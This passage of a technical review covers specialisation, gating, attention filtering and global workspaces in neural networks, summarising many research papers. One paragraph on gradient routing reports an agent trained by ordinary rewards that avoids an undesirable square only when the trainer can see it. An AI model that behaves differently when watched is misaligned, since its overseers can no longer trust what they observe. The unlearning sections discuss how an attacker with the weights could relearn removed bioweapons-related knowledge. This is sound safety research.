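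The 25.9-point average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. The drop was 32.0 points in formal reasoning, 20.4 in language, 16.0 in physical reasoning and 7.9 in social reasoning, where the difference from other domains was not statistically significant. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average drop of 19.1 points.

Besides disabling units, this intervention feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer. When the team only set the units to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by just 1.5 to 8.5 points within a domain and by less than 1 point elsewhere. The model is therefore fairly robust to this damage, and its units are much less specialised than the brain areas whose loss leaves a patient unable to recognise faces.

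Similar wording explains part of why tasks in the same domain share units, but probably not all of it. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that handles the language tasks but fails at the rest. They found a division between language and everything else, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. They also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, and the best of these groupings matched the four domains at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A grouping by shared units matched them at 0.78.

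The choice of the top 0.1% matters more. With the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio between them fell from more than four to 1.4. Larger sets overlap more simply because of their size, but the effects of the interventions also became less specific to a domain. In Qwen2.5-32B, interfering with the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and by 16.6 points across them. A small core of specialised units therefore sits among many less specialised ones that also contribute. The analysis leaves out attention and covers only the last token before the answer, so it can miss shared processing earlier in the text.

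These results concern functional specialisation and do not establish structural modularity. Units for all four domains lie side by side in the middle and later layers, and they read from and write to the same lists of numbers. Zhou and colleagues found a similar mixture inside individual experts.

### What makes a network divide its work

Han and colleagues suggest that varied tasks are enough to produce specialised units. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, guess their motives and work out the path of a bullet, all at once. If the same units carry all this information, the signals can interfere. During training, an adjustment that improves one ability may also damage another that uses the same weights. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by training models on more and less varied data.

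Brains have further reasons to divide their work, since activity uses energy and connections take up space and material. In the simulations of evolution that Salatiello reviewed, penalising connections was enough to make networks modular. The training of these language models does not penalise the number of active units, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation does not require pressure to save energy. Their finding leaves open whether separate wiring requires some such penalty.

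Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied wiring in a small, fully connected network that had to compute four outputs from four input numbers. Each output depended on only one input, so the simplest solution was four separate channels. Ordinary training instead produced a network that mixed the inputs in its early layers and unmixed them later.

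Penalising the squares of the weights, which is common in AI training, left the channels mixed. Penalising their absolute sizes, the closest equivalent to limiting wiring, removed many connections, but in a simple linear network the rest still did not form separate channels. Penalising activity, roughly equivalent to limiting energy use, produced modules but left some units permanently inactive.

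Noise also produced modules, but only when it grew with activity. The team added random noise to each unit's activity h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, the noise has the same variance for every unit, and no modules appeared. The network separated into four channels with α = 1, which resembles the noise in some biological neurons, and with α = 2.

A network with mixed channels relies on cancellation, so noise can cause errors that separate channels avoid. For example, two units might each have an activity of 10 that depends only on the second input, while the first output adds one and subtracts the other. Their contributions cancel, and the output is correct. But if each activity fluctuates independently by about 10%, the difference fluctuates by about 1.4, and the second input disturbs an output that should not depend on it.

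Qian and colleagues turned the effect of the noise into a penalty that works without any noise:

penalty = Σ w²|h|^α, summed over all connections

Here w is a connection's weight and h is the activity of the unit it comes from. With α = 0, activity has no effect, and the penalty is the ordinary one on squared weights, which does not discourage mixing. With α = 2, the penalty is largest for strong connections from highly active units, and the network again formed four channels.

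The team trained some networks with the new penalty and others with the ordinary one, then added 10% noise to the units of both, which is a mild form of damage. Networks trained with the new penalty had lower errors, but only when there was enough training data for modules to form.

The amount of data a flexible network needs to discover that functions are separate rises steeply with the number of functions. If one function needs m examples, discovering that D functions are separate takes on the order of D × m^D examples. With m = 10, that is 40,000 examples for four functions and 800 million for eight, ignoring constants. If a designer already knows that the functions are separate and builds in separate channels, about ten examples are enough in principle.

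Built-in channels also helped networks handle data unlike their training data. The team trained networks to compute a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only points where both had the same sign. A network with a separate channel for each input was almost as accurate on points with opposite signs, while networks without separate channels did much worse. In two or three of 20 runs, however, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well but failed on the new points.

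### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Built-in structure does not guarantee specialisation unless the separation is very strict. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) joined two densely connected sub-networks of 100 units by a variable number of connections. Each sub-network received a different handwritten digit. The whole network had to identify one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. The obvious division of labour is for each sub-network to recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

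Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a standard quantity called Q, which compares the connections within parts to what one would expect if the connections were random. For this network,

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

where p is the fraction of possible connections between the sub-networks that exist. Q is 0 when every unit connects to every other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the links between the sub-networks disappear.

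They measured functional specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow output layer to see which digit it could read from each sub-network, found the weights most useful for recognising each digit, and checked how much a sub-network's activity changed when only the other digit changed. On the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when p fell below 1%, or about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On the second, it rose substantially once p fell below about 11%. At Q = 0.35, where p is about 18%, the sub-networks could have little or no specialisation.

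The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger systems. Han and colleagues found specialised units in language models that had no separate parts, while Béna and Goodman found that separate parts could end up doing much the same job. They suggest that designers who want specialisation need either extremely narrow connections or some other way to induce it.

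### Experts with assigned jobs

EMO uses document pools to encourage experts to specialise, without assigning each one a subject. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) assigns the roles in advance. Its four experts, called language, logic, social and world, are modelled on human brain networks. The researchers made four copies of each layer of an existing language model, including its attention, and added a router that sends each token to one copy.

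Training had three stages:

1. The team trained the experts on 3,055 examples, mostly with step-by-step solutions. A language model labelled each sentence with one of the four experts, and only that expert fully processed the sentence's tokens.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the routers on the same examples, so that the routers learned to choose an expert without the labels.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, with no labels and no constraint on the routing.

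The experts largely kept their specialisations through the third stage, although it made up most of the training. When the team removed the logic expert, scores on two mathematics tests fell sharply. Removing the social expert raised them slightly, so it seems to have been interfering. Removing the language expert hurt performance on nearly everything. The design therefore cannot confine damage to one domain if the damaged expert is the one all the others rely on.

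Dividing the model into parts lowered its average score, and assigning jobs to the parts recovered some of the loss. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their model with a monolithic version and with a version that had four copies of each layer but no assigned jobs, all trained on the same data. For a base model with 3 billion weights, the average over four tests of reasoning and knowledge was 41.3% for the monolithic version, 37.8% without assigned jobs and 39.4% with them. For one with 1 billion weights, the averages were 25.4%, 22.2% and 25.1%. They describe their model as matching or outperforming comparable baselines, but the monolithic version had a slightly higher average at both sizes.

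The method also does not always work. In a variant where the experts shared their attention, as they do in ordinary mixtures of experts, the model specialised with a 1-billion-weight base but not with a 3-billion-weight one. The main version specialised at both sizes, but the team did not test anything larger. Even in the main version, information passes between experts, because each can use information from all the preceding text and later layers receive the output of whichever expert ran.

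### Controlling which weights learn from which data

A more direct way to assign a job is to control which weights each training example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with masks on the gradient. The network processes every example as usual, but a mask blocks or scales the resulting adjustments in chosen places. For a unit with activity a and a mask value m, the program computes

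a′ = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The function stop(a) has the same value as a, but training treats it as a constant. Therefore a′ always equals a, and the mask does not affect the network's output. The gradient passing back through a is multiplied by m, so no gradient passes when m is 0.

In a simple demonstration, the team trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. The digits 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A decoder given all 32 numbers could reconstruct every digit. A second decoder, given only the last 16, could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for all the other digits.

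The main use of the method is to remove knowledge. Cloud and colleagues added extra units to a small language model and trained it on children's stories so that stories about forests and trees mostly changed those units. They then deleted the extra units and briefly trained the model on other stories, which repaired some of the damage to its general performance.

Filtering the forest stories out of the training data is the obvious alternative, and it works well if the developer can identify all of them. When the team labelled only some, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, though the model also became worse at other stories. This is probably due to an effect the team calls absorption. Once the extra units have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

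This works only if the extra units are active on unlabelled stories. The team also tried a design with two separate experts, one for labelled forest stories and one for everything else. This strict separation was a disadvantage because the second expert learned about forests from the unlabelled forest stories, so deleting the forest expert removed the knowledge only if every forest story had a label.

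Removal did far more damage to general performance in a larger model with 0.7 billion weights. The team directed what the model learned from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 units in each of eight layers. When they deleted these units, prediction error rose by 1.69 on biology texts related to bioweapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage became selective only after further training. The team trained the model for 32 steps on web text and then, to test whether the knowledge would return, on two of the biology texts. The error was then 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts and 0.03 above it on web text.

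Cloud and colleagues also used gradient routing to train an agent that could reach two kinds of square in a small grid, one desirable and one not. The trainer could see which kind the agent had reached in only some episodes. An agent trained by ordinary rewards learned to avoid the undesirable square when the trainer could see it and to seek it otherwise. Gradient routing gave each kind of square its own expert, and the team could steer the agent by relying on the expert for the desirable kind. With 5% of squares visible to the trainer, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision.

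Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of the model for the knowledge they wanted to remove. In their larger model, with 254 million weights, this was 64 of the 4,096 units in each layer's small network and one of its 32 attention heads, which are parallel components that each perform attention separately. The labels then determined what each text could change:

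| Training text | Reserved part | Rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | Active and learning | Active but not learning |
| Unlabelled | Active and learning | Active and learning |
| Labelled as other subjects | Switched off | Active and learning |

After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. The procedure in the last row of the table prepares the model for this by training the rest of it to work without that part. The method also blocks changes to the weights, whereas the earlier method blocked the gradient at the units' outputs. Shilov and colleagues explain that the earlier method disturbs the training of the remaining weights and still lets some information reach them.

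They tested how well the method works when some labels are missing by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-weight model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled number. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but the 64-million-weight model was the largest they tested for it.

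In a more realistic test, the larger model learned from Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The team compared selective gradient masking with two filters, one that left out only articles labelled as biology and one that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also slowed learning, so reaching the same general performance took about 5 or 6% more computation.

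The knowledge was also hard to restore. An attacker who has the weights can train the model further on biology, but it took 350 steps of this training to reduce the model's error to that of an ordinary model. It also took 350 steps with the stricter filter, 325 with the weaker one, and only 50 with RMU, which suppresses knowledge after training.

This is robustness to only one kind of attack by a hostile user. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. They also measured only prediction error, because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

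### Whether emergence makes design unnecessary

If training produces specialised parts unaided, a developer who wants only high average scores has little reason to design them in. The monolithic models did slightly better than the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, and selective gradient masking increased the compute needed for training.

Removing an ability is harder, because an emergent part has no definite boundary. In experiments by Han and colleagues, the top 0.1% of units for a task were fairly specific to its domain, but many other units also contributed. Deleting only the most specific units may leave most of the ability in place, while deleting more damages other abilities. Cloud and colleagues argue that the exact sub-network for a task is very hard to find after training. They cite Michelle Lo and colleagues (2024), whose models quickly relearned concepts that researchers had tried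 to remove.

An emergent part is also hard to check, because nobody specified what it should contain. Researchers have to locate it again in each new model, and what they find depends on the tasks and the cut-off they choose. With gradient routing, the developer knows before training which weights to delete and can test the model after deleting them.

Designers can choose which weights belong to a part, but the knowledge meant for it can still end up elsewhere. Some knowledge of Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. Some abilities also overlap too much to separate cleanly. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing the weapons knowledge may unavoidably weaken the model's grasp of biology.

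## Gates and attention as filters inside a network

Most networks compute their filters from the input, so what gets through changes from one word or image to the next. These filters can't guarantee that irrelevant input stays out, as a fixed filter can. How well they work depends largely on whether they remove a signal or only weaken it.

### Weakening a signal and removing it

A gate multiplies a signal by a number that the network computes, usually with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1. The sigmoid never reaches 0, so a sigmoid gate always lets some of the signal through. For example, a score of −4 gives 0.018, which shrinks a signal of 10 to 0.18.

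A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next, so small leaks add up. The best-known gated network of this kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. In its usual modern form, one gate sets how much of the old state to keep. If that gate stays at 0.99, 61% of the original state remains after 50 steps and 13% after 200.

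Attention also weakens signals, by giving some tokens less weight than others. An attention head uses a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and two lists called a key and a value for each available token. It multiplies the query by each key to score the tokens, and softmax turns the scores into weights, as it does in an expert router. The head returns the weighted sum of the values.

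Suppose the relevant token has a score of 4 and a value of 10, and a distractor has a score of 1 and a value of 50. Their weights are 0.953 and 0.047, so the output is 11.9 instead of 10. With ten such distractors, the relevant token's weight falls to 0.668 and the output rises to 23.3. No distractor gets a weight of exactly 0, and many weak ones can together outweigh the relevant token.

Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest. With k = 1, the output is exactly 10, the correct value, however many distractors there are. But if one distractor scores 4.1, hard selection returns 50, while softmax over the two tokens returns 31. This abrupt switch also makes hard selection harder to train, as it does hard routing.

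A narrow bottleneck limits how much information passes through, but not which information. If a layer reduces two numbers to their sum, later layers receive 4 for both (1, 3) and (2, 2). Training determines what the bottleneck keeps, so a distractor can still pass through if it helped predict the answers in the training data.

### How distractors dilute attention

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied this dilution in language models that had to find an answer in up to 128,000 tokens of text. One passage contained the answer. The rest were either hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the same topic without the answer, or easier ones, such as repeated filler sentences. In slightly simplified form, the answer passage's share of a head's attention is

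share = 1 / (1 + N × [(1 − p)e^(−A) + pe^(−B)])

Here N is the number of distractor passages, all about as long as the answer passage, and p is the fraction of them that are hard. A measures how far the scores of easy distractors fall below the answer passage's score, and B measures the same gap for hard distractors. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, A was about 7 to 10 and B was about 2 to 3.

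With N = 1,000, A = 8 and B = 2, the answer passage gets 75% of the attention if there are no hard distractors. Its share falls to 37% if 1% of the distractors are hard, 7% if 10% are, and 0.7% if all are, so the first 10% cause nearly all of the drop.

Accuracy followed a similar but much gentler curve. The largest model tested, Qwen3-Next-80B, answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly with only filler around the answer, 84.5% when hard distractors replaced 10% of the filler, and 77.5% when they replaced all of it. Half the drop came from replacing the first 10%. On three other sets of questions, that share was 22%, 32% and 67%. Each figure rests on only 200 questions, but all four shares are above the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm.

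Partial filtering therefore achieves little. Gao and colleagues started with texts in which 80% of the distractors were hard and removed the hard ones step by step. Until the texts were down to 47,000 tokens, this raised accuracy no more than removing random passages from texts with mostly random distractors, so the gain came from shortening the text. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only when almost none were left.

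They also tried to sharpen attention in a trained model by dividing all the scores by 0.9 before softmax, which gives the highest scores more weight. This lowered accuracy, probably because the rest of the network had adapted to ordinary softmax during training.

### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

A network can instead learn with hard selection from the start. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, provided the clearest early test of this idea. They divided a recurrent network into modules, typically six, each with its own weights and state. Every step of the sequence has four stages:

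1. Each module forms a query from its own state and divides its attention between the real input and a null input, which consists of zeros.
2. The modules compete. Those that give the least attention to the null input become active, and their number is fixed in advance.
3. Each active module updates its state from what it has read, using its own small LSTM or a similar gated network. The other modules keep their states exactly as they were.
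4. The active modules read from the states of all the modules, including inactive ones, through a second attention mechanism.

Suppose four modules give the real input 90%, 20%, 60% and 30% of their attention, and the two with the highest shares become active. The module with 60% receives the input scaled by 0.6, because the rest of its attention went to an input of zeros. The design combines hard selection of modules with soft weighting of their input. Because the number of active modules is fixed, some modules must update even when the input contains nothing useful.

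In the copying test, a network received ten digits followed by a run of blanks, and then had to reproduce the digits. The team trained the networks with 50 blanks and tested them on changed data with 200. The modular network's loss stayed at 0.00, compared with 3.56 for the larger of two LSTMs and 0.54 for a transformer. An inactive module can hold its state unchanged through any number of blanks, so it avoids the leak described above.

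However, much of this advantage seems to come from attention within the network rather than from modules. When Goyal and colleagues removed the competition for input and used a single module that could attend to its own state, the loss was only 0.2, far below that of the LSTMs. Removing communication between several modules did more harm, with losses from 0.56 to 5.0.

Another test of changed data used handwritten digits that the network read pixel by pixel. The team trained on images of 14 × 14 pixels and tested on larger ones. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

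| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM with 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The design clearly did best on the two larger sizes with four active modules. At 19 × 19 pixels, activating a fifth module lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 43.1%, below that of the LSTM and the transformer, but activating all six raised it again. Robustness therefore did not fall steadily as more modules were activated, though these are averages of three trials, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Goyal and colleagues reported that too few active modules tended to make training harder and too many reduced the gain on changed data, so a designer has to find the right number by experiment.

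A test with a simulated running robot gives better evidence that selection itself helps. The networks learned to imitate an expert from images, and the team then disturbed the robot's joints. The LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500. The modular network's reward fell from 5,300 to 3,800 with three of its six modules active, and from 5,500 to 2,700 with all six active. Dividing the network into modules therefore helped little here unless some of them stayed inactive.

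The team tested how well the agent handled irrelevant input in a small grid world where it had to fetch a particular object. The modular agent succeeded every time when the other objects were of kinds it had seen in training. It sometimes failed when they were of new kinds, but it still did much better than an agent with an LSTM.

*Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2021) trains the parts of such a network at different speeds. It updates the active modules over short stretches of experience and the attention mechanisms over stretches four times as long. Agents trained this way learned grid-world tasks from fewer examples than agents with the original design. Reversing the roles worked much less well, which suggests that keeping the filters stable helps while the modules adapt.

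### Gates in today's attention layers

These experiments used small networks, and most language models since then have kept softmax attention. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so an attention head has to assign all of its weight even when none of the input is relevant. Many models place that weight on the first token of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. The null input in Goyal's design avoids this problem.

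Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after each attention head:

gated output = Y × σ(xW)

Y is the head's output, x is the list of numbers for the current token, and W is a table of learned weights. In the most effective version, every number in Y has its own gate. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, gate values averaged 0.116, so most gates were nearly closed. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76.

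Filtering explains only part of that improvement. Normalising each head's output instead of gating it, which blocks nothing, lowered perplexity to 5.85, about two thirds of the full improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the added nonlinearity, which lets the layer compute functions it otherwise could not. Filtering also seems to matter, because a gate that could close only halfway reached a perplexity of 5.90 and left 45.1% of the attention on the first token.

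The gate also helped with long texts, but only beyond the length used in training. Two smaller models, one with gates and one without, trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, they scored almost the same on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. The team then extended both models' range to 128,000 tokens without further training, and at that length the gated model scored 58.8 and the other 31.7. This result is a form of robustness to changed data, since the texts were longer than any in training. The experiment did not vary the amount of irrelevant text separately from length.

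The gate cannot replace top-k selection because it acts after the head has mixed the tokens together. It can suppress a head's output when it contains nothing useful, but it cannot choose which tokens the head mixes.

### What irrelevant text does to language models

Even an obviously irrelevant sentence can affect a model's answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the score a model gives the correct next word before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, this would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third.

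The team traced the effect in five open models with up to 8 billion weights. Some middle-layer heads that retrieve answers gave little attention to the irrelevant text, but this did not protect the model. When the team blocked attention from the final position to that text in all the heads of those layers, the score for the right word rose by at most 0.17. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a run without the text removed 41–90% of the loss. The text's effect had therefore already reached these layers by other routes. The replacement was a poor filter because it also removed 45–87% of the benefit of a sentence that stated the answer.

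A narrower intervention was more selective. In a small set of attention heads, the irrelevant text drew attention away from the question, which reduced the heads' contribution to the right answer. Kukreja and colleagues prevented about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of a model's total, from reading the added text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks and preserved most of the benefit of useful text. They had chosen the heads using a single task, so the same few heads seem to cause errors in several.

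Newer models vary widely in how well they ignore irrelevant rules. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave models a four-step deduction hidden among such rules. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b answered every problem correctly with 128 irrelevant rules, whereas the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. On the logic problems in *QMFOL* (2026), 20 irrelevant rules reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 26.39%, the largest drop among the models tested. Padding the problems with 600 tokens of unimportant text had little effect, so the rules themselves caused most of the drop.

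Distractors reduce accuracy most when they look relevant. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the number of distractors fixed and made them more similar to the target. Accuracy fell in mathematics and especially in analogy problems, where each distractor suggested a different rule. Accuracy did not fall in problems where the question named the people or things to follow, since the names were enough to identify the relevant facts.

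Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models reasoned longer and answered less accurately as distractors became more similar to the question. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), models trained to reason mentioned distracting objects in images more often than their base models did, and in wrong answers they often treated these objects as evidence.

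### Filtering before knowing what matters

A filter must act early to save work and keep out distractions, but what is relevant may become clear only later. Suppose someone asks where the director of a film was born. One document names the director, and another gives the director's birthplace without mentioning the film. A filter that compares each document with the question may discard the second, because its relevance is clear only after reading the first.

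Gao and colleagues recommend keeping distractors out of the text even if that means missing some relevant documents. Their results support this only in part, because they always included the passage with the answer and so didn't measure the harm of leaving it out, only the harm of letting distractors in. A filter strict enough to remove nearly all hard distractors is also more likely to remove the biography.

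Hard selection inside a network can also discard input that is needed later. In Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, a module that loses the competition does not receive that step's input, and the network does not go back to it. This caused no trouble in the copying test, where blanks are easy to recognise. Softmax attention in a transformer has an advantage here because it only weakens signals. Every token stays available, so a later token can still attend to one that earlier tokens gave little weight.

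Another solution is to start filtering only after a first, unfiltered pass. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision network that processes each image several times. After the first pass, a second pathway combines the results with information about the task to produce a map of numbers *a* between −1 and 1. On the next pass, each layer multiplies its signals by 1 + 0.5*a*, so the gates range from 0.5 to 1.5. They can halve a signal in one layer but never remove it, which leaves room for correction.

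The test used photographs of celebrities, in which most people with blonde hair were women. The network had to classify each person's sex, and its first pass relied partly on hair colour. After one round of gating, it relied more on facial features and less on hair, without any instruction about which parts of the picture to use, and its accuracy improved.

The gates worsened performance when they favoured the wrong location. In another task, a cue directed the network to one of two striped patches, and the network had to report which patch had rotated. It needed a rotation of 8.2 degrees to succeed half the time when the cue was right, 8.8 degrees when the cue was neutral and 10.1 degrees when it was wrong. Salehi and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something obvious because they are attending to something else.

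This work aimed to model the brain and mostly used simple images. The method also loses two benefits of early filtering. The network has to process the whole image at least once, so the first pass saves no computation, and distractions in the image can influence the gates themselves.

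## Combining modules through a shared workspace

Gates and attention control what each part of a network receives, but when several specialised modules work on one problem, the designer also has to decide how they exchange results. One option is a workspace, a shared channel of limited capacity that all modules can read and compete to write to. Small networks built this way can combine knowledge held in separate modules, and something similar has emerged in large language models without being designed in. A workspace can protect a system from bad inputs, but the system then depends heavily on the channel.

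### The theory as an architecture

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later worked out how the brain might implement it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe the brain as a collection of specialised processors for vision, language, movement and so on, which work quickly and in parallel but mostly in isolation. The workspace temporarily selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all the processors, so that any of them can act on it.

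Because the workspace has limited capacity, it needs a way to select what enters. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, describe attention as the policy for admitting relevant information and excluding the rest. In the brain, entry seems to be abrupt. A stimulus that crosses the threshold sets off widespread, lasting activity after about a quarter of a second, while a weaker one causes a brief local response. Dehaene and Naccache call this abrupt change ignition. The theory holds that people are conscious of whatever has entered the workspace, but an engineer can use the architecture without accepting that claim.

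A shared workspace needs fewer connections than direct communication between modules. If ten modules communicate directly, each needs a link to the nine others, which makes 90 one-way links. With a workspace, each module needs one link in and one link out, or 20 in total. Adding an eleventh module takes two more links instead of 20. The drawbacks are that all the modules need a common format for their messages, and information that isn't selected for the workspace doesn't reach the other modules.

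### Two ways to build one

In Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, active modules read directly from each other's states. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaced these direct exchanges with a small set of memory slots. At each step, the modules compete through attention to write to the slots, and then every module reads the updated contents. Training the whole system together determines what the modules write and what their messages mean.

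VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, proposed connecting existing modules, such as one network trained on images and another trained on text. Each module keeps its own internal format, and small learned networks translate between that format and a shared one. Part of the training relies on cycle consistency, meaning that a caption translated into the image format and back should come out unchanged. They left open how attention should learn what to admit to the workspace, but suggested possible training goals, including reward, survival and the system's ability to predict itself.

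### Addition in repeated steps

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a small model that adds by counting up. To work out 3 + 2, it starts at 2 and adds one three times. An input module supplies the digit 2, an increment module adds one, and an output module gives the answer. The router is an LSTM that receives the other number, 3, and computes a gate for each module at every step, with the three gates adding up to 1.

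At each step, the new contents of the workspace are

W = G_in × v + G_inc × o + G_out × d

Here v and d are the states of the input and output modules, translated into the workspace's format. The increment module computes o from the previous contents of the workspace, and the three G's are the gates. Suppose each gate is either fully open or fully closed. The router first opens G_in, which puts 2 in the workspace. It then opens G_inc for three steps, which changes the contents to 3, then 4, then 5. Finally it opens G_out, and the output module gives 5. The model keeps only the last digit of a sum, so 9 + 4 gives 3.

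In the first version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed everything except the router by hand. They represented a digit as a list of ten numbers with a single 1 in it, and the increment module moved the 1 along by one place. The router learned the right sequence for every pair of numbers, and accuracy was 100%. In the second version, the digits were handwritten, the translators and the increment module were learned networks, and accuracy was 90%. The team supplied the correct gate sequences while the increment module was learning, so the division of labour did not emerge from training alone in this version either.

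They also tested the model on values of the first number that were left out of training. The workspace model did better than an LSTM and a transformer in every condition except when the networks trained on 1 to 7 and had to add 8. However, this test used the hand-designed modules. The increment module was already correct for every digit, so the router only had to generalise how many times to call it, while the LSTM and the transformer had to learn addition itself. The result shows the value of having the right operation built in, but it can't show how much the workspace contributed.

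### Recombining a message or relaying it

When training determines what modules write to a workspace, it can be hard to tell which of them does the computing. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) develops a test for this. Its example is the question "Where is the football?" One module has records of who holds each object, and another has records of where each person is. The first module could send the holder's name, which the second would look up in its own records. The paper calls this recombination. But if the first module can also work out the location, it could send the answer for the second to pass on, which the paper calls relay.

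Accuracy can't distinguish relay from recombination, because both give the right answer. Ablation, which means disabling a part, can't either, because both fail when the channel is cut. Researchers often go further and insert a message from a different input to see whether the answer changes to match it. This usually doesn't distinguish them either, because both tend to produce the same new answer.

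He and Wu therefore chose pairs of inputs for which the predictions differ. In the first input, the holder of the football is Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill is the holder, and he is in the kitchen. They ran the model on the first input but replaced the first module's message with the one it wrote for the second. If the receiving module ignores the message, the answer is still "room". If it relays a finished answer from the message, the answer is "kitchen". If it takes Bill's name from the message and looks up his location in its own records, the answer is "hospital", which He and Wu call the hybrid answer. They checked the test on four small networks built either to relay or to recombine, and it was right in all 4,096 cases.

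Their main model is a small language model with 6.9 million weights and four modules that communicate only through a workspace. It computes each word of an answer in four rounds. In each round every module writes a message p, and the workspace broadcasts a weighted mixture:

b = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + π₃p₃ + π₄p₄

A softmax over the four modules and an empty option sets the weights π. The part of the model that produces words cannot read the workspace, so a message can affect the answer only through the module that receives it.

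Four trained copies of this model answered 98% of the questions that needed both sets of records. Switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions, and by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one set. With the replaced message, 97.2% of the answers were hybrid, up from 0.4% without it, and 1.0% matched relay. The message worked by changing which record the receiving module looked up. When He and Wu left the new message in place but restored the module's original lookup, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

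The same architecture can also learn to relay. He and Wu trained two models in which the sending module could read both sets of records, and scrambled the receiving module's records while training one of them. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. But the model trained on scrambled records relayed in 511 of 512 cases, while the other recombined in all 512. In a different design, where one module could read all the records and the output could read the workspace, the modules hardly used the broadcast. When He and Wu set everything the modules received from it to zero, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct.

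Competition was unnecessary in this small system. The modules still recombined messages when He and Wu fixed all the weights at one fifth. This may not hold for larger systems, since each input here described only four people, four objects and four places, so there was little to select from.

### A workspace nobody designed

Monolithic language models develop specialised units for different kinds of reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked in Anthropic's Claude models for a complement to these units, a common format that many parts of the model can use. Because people can usually put into words whatever they are conscious of, the researchers searched for internal activity that the model could put into words.

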